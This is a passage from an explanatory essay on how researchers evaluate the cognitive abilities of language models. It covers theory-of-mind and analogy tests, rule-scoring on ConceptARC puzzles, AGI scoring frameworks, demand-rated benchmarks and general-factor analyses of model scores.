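Researchers can find it hard to agree on which of a test's demands are incidental. Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet in a new order. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting along the alphabet, which models do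 badly. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs solved such puzzles. That supports their explanation for GPT-4, though models without such tools will still give wrong answers.

The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59, for example, isn't the method taught in school. Millière and Rathkopf would still count it as competence if it worked for sums in general, but they wouldn't count a table of memorised sums, because it couldn't handle new ones. Their standard is fair, but it makes testing harder, because a method that people don't use may fail where no person would. The test therefore has to cover cases that wouldn't be worth testing in people.

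### Do language models have a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The usual test is a false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children under four say the box. Sally's false belief is a control, because if she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble was.

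In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent GPT models solved most of the false-belief tasks he gave them. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate. Within weeks, Tomer Ullman of Harvard changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam had filled the bag herself.

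Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, had stricter controls. Each of its 40 tasks came in eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true and some with the contents and label swapped, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

Ullman's variations showed that GPT-3.5's success was fragile, but not why. In 2024, Jones and Bergen, who also ran the Turing tests, and two colleagues investigated this by rewording the stories to supply one missing inference at a time. Models often did better when the story stated that someone looking at a transparent bag recognises what is in it. So part of the models' difficulty was with common sense about containers rather than with beliefs as such. But people don't need this help, and the four researchers concluded that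 the models still lacked a robust humanlike theory of mind.

Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA 2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests that included false beliefs, irony, hints and faux pas. GPT-4 scored as well as or better than people on most of them but did badly on faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. LLaMA 2 scored higher than people on that test. GPT-4's low score understated its ability. It had mostly answered that the story didn't state whether the speaker knew, but it did very well when asked which was more likely. LLaMA 2's high score came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know, which was correct on the original test but which continued even in altered stories where the speaker probably knew.

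In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues questioned whether such stories test the right thing. They distinguished predicting what a partner will do from acting sensibly on that prediction. For example, someone who expects an opponent to play rock should play paper. In repeated games against partners with very simple strategies, leading open models could often predict the partner's move but had trouble adapting to it. People who can predict a move can normally adapt to it, so a psychologist testing people has less need to check both.

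Researchers in 2026 still warn that tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. Prunty and colleagues point out that a model can score high on a theory-of-mind test by matching the items to similar ones in its training data, and may then fail in new situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on the opposite problem, in which a model without chat training may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right ending. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people, including on theory of mind, and found that newer models' answers are closer to people's but still well short of a match. The comparison measures similarity, so it doesn't settle whether the models work out what other people believe.

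### Scoring the reason as well as the answer

One way to check whether a correct answer reflects real ability is to ask for the rule that produced it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles are based on 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside or above and below.

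The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words, as people had done in an earlier study. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. It fitted the examples and gave the correct grid.

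Models usually received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, while people saw pictures. The table shows results for models that could also run programs. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids only.

| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
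| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People, pictures | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Judged by grids alone, o3 did slightly better than people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The size of this gap depends on how we count the human rules that nobody could classify. If we leave those rules out, people gave the intended rule 91% of the time. If all of those rules missed the intended idea, the figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. People might also have used number tricks if they had seen numbers, but nobody has tested this.

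A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Claude, for example, described adding numbers by the schoolbook method when it had used a different one. In this study, however, the stated rule matched the model's answer grid in more than 90% of the cases examined, including cases where both were wrong, so the rules are reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. But the models often changed their approach. When they tried 48 of the puzzles three times, their rules fell into the same category every time in only a little over half the cases.

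When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the scores instead understated how often the models found the rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misread the picture, for instance by getting the size of the grid wrong, so they could identify a rule and still fail to apply it correctly.

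The study did not score the rules of any newer models. In a small additional test, the researchers tested GPT-5.2 on puzzles from the related ARC-AGI-1 set, replacing the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect that training had fitted the model to the usual digits. Strings of symbols may also be harder for a model to read, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

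*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write a program for the puzzle's rule, recognise examples that follow it, invent a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from a finished grid. On 400 public puzzles, the models' accuracy was 25 to 52 percentage points lower when they had to pass all five extra tests than when they had to produce one grid. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time.

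Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance on each would pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. More importantly, nobody gave the five tests to a sample of people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner calls judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". People who grasp a rule can plausibly use it in all five ways, but without a human baseline this remains an assumption. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra.

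### What a careful experimenter does

Before running a test, a careful experimenter lists the ways a model could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. It might pass because it has seen the items, found an accidental clue or guessed. It might fail because of the answer format, a lack of time to reason or an instruction it misread. Mitchell considers such scepticism, including about one's own hypothesis, perhaps the most important principle, and thinks AI researchers largely ignore it.

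The next step is to design control conditions in which these explanations predict different results, as Pfungst did. A control can also discredit the test itself. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logical reasoning tests when prompted to avoid logical reasoning, so a high score on those tests evidently isn't good evidence of that ability.

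The experimenter also varies the items, because a rule that works by accident on one example will usually fail on others. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with three each in the original set. The best of the openly available models they tested got 63% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of those failures are probably slips in carrying out a correct rule, so the experimenter has to examine the errors as well as count them.

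Errors can show what is difficult for a model. In the study that scored rules, o3 did better than people on puzzles about counting (80% vs. 61%) but worse on puzzles about removing stray marks from a picture (47% vs. 89%). Counting puzzles often have small answers, while removing stray marks means reproducing the rest of the picture. The researchers concluded that models have trouble producing complex grids, whatever the idea behind the puzzle.

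Finally, other researchers have to repeat the experiment and look for other explanations of the result. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a wooden shape that helped another shape up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the babies preferred the shape that pushed the climber down. The psychologist who led the original study replied in 2015 that the second group's puppets might have made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

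That took 17 years, and Mitchell complains that AI conferences tend to reject this kind of work as incremental. A company may also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, before anyone can finish such work.

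## Which tests can show a varied profile of abilities?

A controlled experiment like Pfungst's can show whether a test-taker has one particular ability. A cognitive profile needs many such results, so researchers must first choose which abilities to include, how to score them, and whether to combine the scores. Three groups have recently made these choices in different ways. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors add up scores for a list of abilities drawn from research on human intelligence. Google DeepMind plans to rank machines against a sample of adults. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others rate the demands of each question and infer a model's abilities from the demands it can meet.

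### Ten domains from the study of human intelligence

Psychologists worked out a list of human abilities by giving many tests to many people and seeing which scores were correlated. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another and, somewhat less reliably, on a test of mental rotation. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to account for these correlations with fewer underlying dimensions than there are tests. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of more than a century of this work.

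CHC theory arranges abilities on three levels. The lowest consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning. At the middle level, related narrow abilities form broad ones, such as reasoning or processing speed. The top level is a single general factor, because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

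In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100. Their standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, and a system that meets it scores 100. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
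| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
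| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got 97% of the available points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 40% in the other seven domains, for a total score of 57. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the strong domains are the ones that benefit most from large amounts of training data.

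The domain scores are averages too. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for text and none for sounds. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for finding a rule from examples, and nothing for adaptation, which the card-sorting test measures. In retrieval, it got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

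The zero for storage means that neither model could learn something new and remember it days later. Developers often work around this by putting everything the model needs into its input or letting it search a collection of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as a substitute for memory. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, who prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, might well give some credit to an assistant that keeps notes between conversations. The storage score therefore depends partly on what counts as part of the system.

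Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks, with examples, but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but two careful graders may give different scores. The human standard is also vague. A score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten domains, which presumably excludes many people with degrees. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

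In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there was no official score to compare with the claims OpenAI and Nvidia made about GPT-6 Astra in September.

### What one zero does to the total

Adding up the points allows a strength to make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the way the scores are combined. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, the generalised mean is

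M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is defined as the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The next table applies these rules to the scores above, as percentages. The last column uses one of Fourati's thought experiments, in which GPT-5's storage score rises from 0 to 30% and nothing else changes.

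| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 30 |

GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by the ordinary average, with double GPT-4's score, but both models scored zero under the other three rules, which therefore showed no progress. If GPT-5 had a modest memory, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points and its geometric mean by 54.

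Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, using a slightly higher total of 58. Because a single zero would make the mean zero, he replaced the zero score with a floor of one-millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on this floor, and no measurement of GPT-5 could establish which floor is right. With the scores in the table, a floor of 1% gives a geometric mean of 39%, one-millionth gives 15%, and a millionth of a millionth gives 4%.

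His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He argues that 24% is more believable than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of about 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But easier puzzles would have given a higher score, so the similarity between the two percentages is weak evidence.

Whether a weakness outweighs a model's strengths depends on the task. A model without long-term memory can translate a letter as well as one that has it, but it would struggle to run a project for several weeks. An ordinary average of its scores would overstate how well it could run the project, while its lowest score would understate how well it could translate the letter.

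The total score also depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for half the total instead of 30%, GPT-5 would score 68. The weights within domains are just as debatable. A model would gain 1 point for learning to adapt to a changing sorting rule and 4 points for no longer inventing facts.

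### Ranking machines among adults

DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, gives no total score. It draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Executive functions include planning, holding back a tempting response and switching between ways of thinking. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

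The evaluation has three stages. In the first, researchers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format, and range from easy to very hard for people. They should also be held out, meaning developers have never seen them and so can't have trained a model on them. An independent body should check the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. This is a lower standard than the AGI score's well-educated adult, and researchers can actually measure it. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system's profile might show the 95th percentile for reasoning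 and the 30th for attention.

A set of ten percentiles is easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but this is true only of each faculty taken separately. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, and if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be about one in 11. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would have an unusually even profile by human standards, and by the same calculation about ten adults in 11 would beat it on at least one faculty.

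Percentiles also stop rising once a system beats everyone in the sample. A system slightly better than the best person gets the same score as one that is vastly better, so the profile can't show further progress in that faculty.

### The tests that are missing

The profiles published by Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical systems. Good benchmarks exist for some faculties, such as problem solving and perception, but there are large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so a high score might reflect contamination of the training data.

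To help fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entrants had about a month to build a benchmark for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Enterprise DNA reports that the prizes totalled $200,000 ($10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and four grand prizes of $25,000) and that the results were due on 1 June. According to an entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the contest's premise was that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning.

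It isn't yet clear whether any of the entries is good enough to fill a gap. Even a clever benchmark would need a representative human sample, an independent check and a private set of questions. The human sample would probably take the longest to collect, since each adult would have to spend many hours on tasks covering ten faculties, or the tasks would have to be split among different adults.

### Rating the questions

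Prunty and colleagues use the high jump to explain why a success rate alone is a poor measure of ability. Knowing that an athlete cleared the bar on 85% of attempts is not much use unless we also know how high it was. If we know the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 scales to measure how demanding the questions in AI benchmarks are. Each scale runs from 0 (not required at all) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. Ten easy sums give more chances to make a mistake than one,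 but don't require better arithmetic. They also measured, separately, how hard each answer is to guess.

Each scale comes with a written description and sample questions for every level. The 2025 preprint gives the Sally–Anne story as an example that might rate level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. The rated questions form a test battery called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

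Prunty and colleagues argue that using one language model to rate the questions that test others need not be circular, because the rater only applies descriptions written by human experts. Zhou and colleagues also had five people rate a sample of questions and settle on agreed ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions in which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, so the score doesn't mean that the model has mastered everything up to that level. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, based on 3,785 questions.

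This score is much less sensitive than an average to the choice of questions. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would have lowered its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability score, would have stayed the same. The score also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, because each question's difficulty comes from the written scale. In the item response model that psychologists use, difficulty comes from the answers of the people or machines tested.

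### What the demand ratings explain

A small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. All four benchmarks are supposed to test reasoning, but the scores differ because the questions make different demands. The model's abilities were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K question has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the hard OlymMATH questions have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH questions, but also a lot of scientific knowledge.

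Zhou and colleagues checked whether the 20 benchmarks in the battery measure what their developers say they measure. They looked for questions that vary widely in how much of the stated abilities they require, and that require little of any other ability. No benchmark met both conditions. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning varied mostly in how much knowledge it required, and a benchmark of medical calculations mainly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a text. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but these examples are a good reason not to rely on benchmark names when labelling the abilities in a cognitive profile.

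In the profiles of 15 language models from three families, larger models had more knowledge, though in some families the largest had little more than the second largest. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds.

### How well the ratings predict success

The most important test of the high-jump idea is whether it predicts results on new questions. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to estimate the model's chance of success on a question from the question's demand ratings and how hard its answer is to guess. They measured how often the classifier gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

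The classifier's average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks absent from its training, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It did about as well as the classifier on familiar tasks and only slightly worse on new tasks, where it scored 0.79, but it fell much further behind on new benchmarks.

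The demand ratings had a clearer advantage in calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier predicts a 70% chance of success, the model succeeds about 70% of the time. On familiar tasks, the classifier's estimates were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for the language model. On new benchmarks, the classifier's error rose to 4 points, still small enough to help decide which questions to send to a person.

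These results support the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the classifier never used the 18 ability scores. It learned from thousands of a model's successes and failures how that model performs under different combinations of demands. People can also predict whether a model will succeed by comparing its profile with a question's demands, as in the DeepSeek example, but Zhou and colleagues say the trained classifier predicts better.

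The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84.3% of the battery correctly, and the battery had very few good questions above level 5. Testing a model such as GPT-6 Astra would require harder questions and probably higher levels. Since the scales have no upper limit, researchers can add levels without changing the scores of older models much, which they can't do with a percentage or a percentile.

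### From questions to jobs

In August 2026 Prunty and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Zhou's, applied the method to jobs, using their own list of 18 relevant abilities. They had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much each of about 19,500 questions required each ability. The models' ratings differed too much for two abilities, attention and remembering to do something later, so Prunty and colleagues dropped them. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that required a lot of one ability tended to require a lot of others too.

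They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six had profiles of a similar shape. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out most in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best scored 2.37.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees and kept 410 of the responses. Each employee named the five most important activities in their job, then imagined a robot helper for each activity and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to carry out a skill) got the most points for almost every kind of work. The researchers then scored a system's suitability for each activity by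 taking the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by the employees' points.

This is a sensible way to choose weights, since the people who set them know the work and don't have to guess what AI can do. But the suitability score only helps an employer decide where to try a system first. It doesn't show how likely the system is to do the job properly or whether it meets the job's minimum requirements.

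The shape of the profiles is also less certain than it looks. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that required factual knowledge and 57.3% of those that required planning, yet their average ability scores were 5.59 for knowledge and 1.99 for planning. Nearly every question required both, so the difference in scores comes from a statistical model that estimates which ability was probably lacking in each failure. After merging, no question had a demand as high as 5, so a score of 5.59 is above any level the battery tested. Level 4 on one scale may also be harder for people than level 4 on another, so these scores can't show that the systems are closer to human level in knowledge than in planning.

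Prunty and colleagues tested the statistical model on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they knew. The correlation between true and estimated abilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the ability. But they simulated the answers using the same assumptions they used to estimate the abilities. They acknowledge that this shows only that the method works if those assumptions are true, and they leave checking it against real tasks for later.

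### Overlapping parts

A profile is easiest to interpret if each score reflects a different ability, but none of the three approaches fully achieves this. GPT-4 couldn't process images, so it lost all 10 points for visual processing and another 4 for visual working memory. The same weakness therefore lowered its AGI score at least twice. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their domains depend on one another, since following a film requires sight, hearing and working memory. DeepMind's list has similar overlaps. Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists often class control of attention as an executive function, and that learning and memory may be hard to test separately.

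If every question that requires planning also requires a good working memory, a model's answers can't show which of the two it lacks. In ADeLe, most of the 18 demands are only moderately correlated, but one of them, learning and abstraction, has correlations above 0.8 with two others. Prunty and colleagues avoided the problem by merging abilities, which made the profile less detailed. A better solution would be to write questions that place a high demand on one ability and few demands on others, as Zhou and colleagues also suggest.

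DeepMind doesn't have to weight the ten faculties against one another, but it still needs weights to combine many tasks into one score for memory or reasoning. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to do this. Zhou and colleagues don't need such weights to estimate an ability, because they derive each one from the success curve for its own scale. To predict success on a question, their classifier learns from a model's results how much each demand matters.

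Demand ratings are also the only one of the three approaches with measured success at prediction. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict answers to written questions, though these are much shorter and tidier than most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score isn't a direct predictor of automation, and Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how the ten faculties relate to real-world performance.

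### What the lists leave out

The AGI score has the widest coverage of any profile that researchers have filled in, since it includes images, sound and memory over several days. ADeLe covers only text, and few of its questions require much spatial reasoning or social understanding. DeepMind's list of abilities is the broadest and includes control of a body, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, but researchers have not filled in a profile from it.

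The three groups disagree about how to treat processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. Zhou and colleagues leave it out because they think it, like working memory, is not very informative about an AI system. Without the speed domain, GPT-5's AGI score would be 60.

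All three profiles describe only a system's abilities, not its tendencies, such as taking risks or misleading people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) is about measuring these tendencies. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's authors hopes that demand scales can be extended to cover them.

A list of human faculties may also miss abilities that only machines have, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Some AI systems can sense their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, or produce images directly, and future systems will almost certainly have abilities that don't fit the list. Burnell and colleagues describe the list as a starting point and say that later versions should include such abilities. They have already added one, language models' ability to take in text directly, without having to see it, hear it or feel it in braille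 as people do. They count this as a form of perception and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

That answer is good enough if the question is whether a machine can do everything people can, because extra abilities don't affect the result. It works less well for describing how machines differ from people. DeepMind's percentiles can't measure an ability that nobody in the human sample has, because any system with even a little of it would outperform everyone. A demand scale doesn't need a human sample, so it could rank machines on such an ability, but researchers would first have to notice the ability and describe its levels in terms people understand.

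## Can machine intelligence be summed up in one number?

Most people who follow AI look at rankings, which require one number for each model, rather than comparing profiles of ten or 18 abilities. Anyone can average a set of scores, but an average of a person's height, income and vocabulary wouldn't mean much. An average means more if the scores tend to rise and fall together, as people's scores on mental tests do.

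### The general factor in people

The general factor at the top of CHC theory goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that every score on a mental test partly reflects a single general ability, which he called *g*, and partly something specific to the test. Across a wide range of tests, people's scores have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

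A made-up example with four tests shows how to extract such a factor.

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Memory for lists | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Number series | 0.63 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Memory for lists | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Mental rotation | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Suppose that the tests have nothing in common except the general factor. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its loading, and the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. For vocabulary, this gives

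loading² = (0.63 × 0.54) / 0.42 = 0.81,

so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for memory and 0.5 for mental rotation. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. The average of the four squares is 0.48, so the factor accounts for 48% of the variation overall. In real studies of people the figure is usually 40–50%.

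We can also use the table to check whether one factor is enough. If it is, then however we split the four tests into two pairs, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same result. Here 0.63 × 0.30, 0.54 × 0.35 and 0.45 × 0.42 all equal 0.189.

Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. It also includes some of the variation specific to each test, so it gives higher percentages. For the table above, the first component captures 59%.

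Psychologists agree that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, but they disagree about why. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of these correlations from *g* as a real capacity that makes people good at many things. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the statistical *g* can appear without such a capacity. If a mind consisted of 100 unrelated small skills and each test used 50 of them at random, two tests would share about 25 skills and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5, even though none of the skills is general.

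### Looking for the factor in models

Researchers have repeated this kind of analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. In an early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, accounted for 82% of the variation.

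Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. For the published version of their study, they took models' test scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 of 3,862 models. The average correlation between 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower factors, like those found in people, but found only one, for knowledge and reading.

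Four of their tests show why the general factor wasn't enough by itself. The tests covered common sense, school arithmetic problems, US history, and a mixture of statistics, algebra and econometrics. They can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the general factor were enough, multiplying the two pairs' correlations would give the same product each time, but the products are 0.45, 0.66 and 0.41. The largest comes from pairing common sense with history and arithmetic with the other mathematics, so each of those pairs has something in common beyond the general factor.

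Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the general factor is stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds of questions per test, and longer tests are more reliable. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good human test battery, and none measured spatial ability.

The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues, cites the disagreement between the one-factor and three-factor results as a sign that the method's preconditions aren't met. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that covered most aspects of human intelligence, and AI researchers may need a different set. But the two results conflict less than they appear to, because the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51,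 so a weaker general factor could underlie all three.

Two studies from 2026 found stronger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The study treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them evidently measure much the same thing. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had results on all five of the main ones.

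| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Single factor, 75% |
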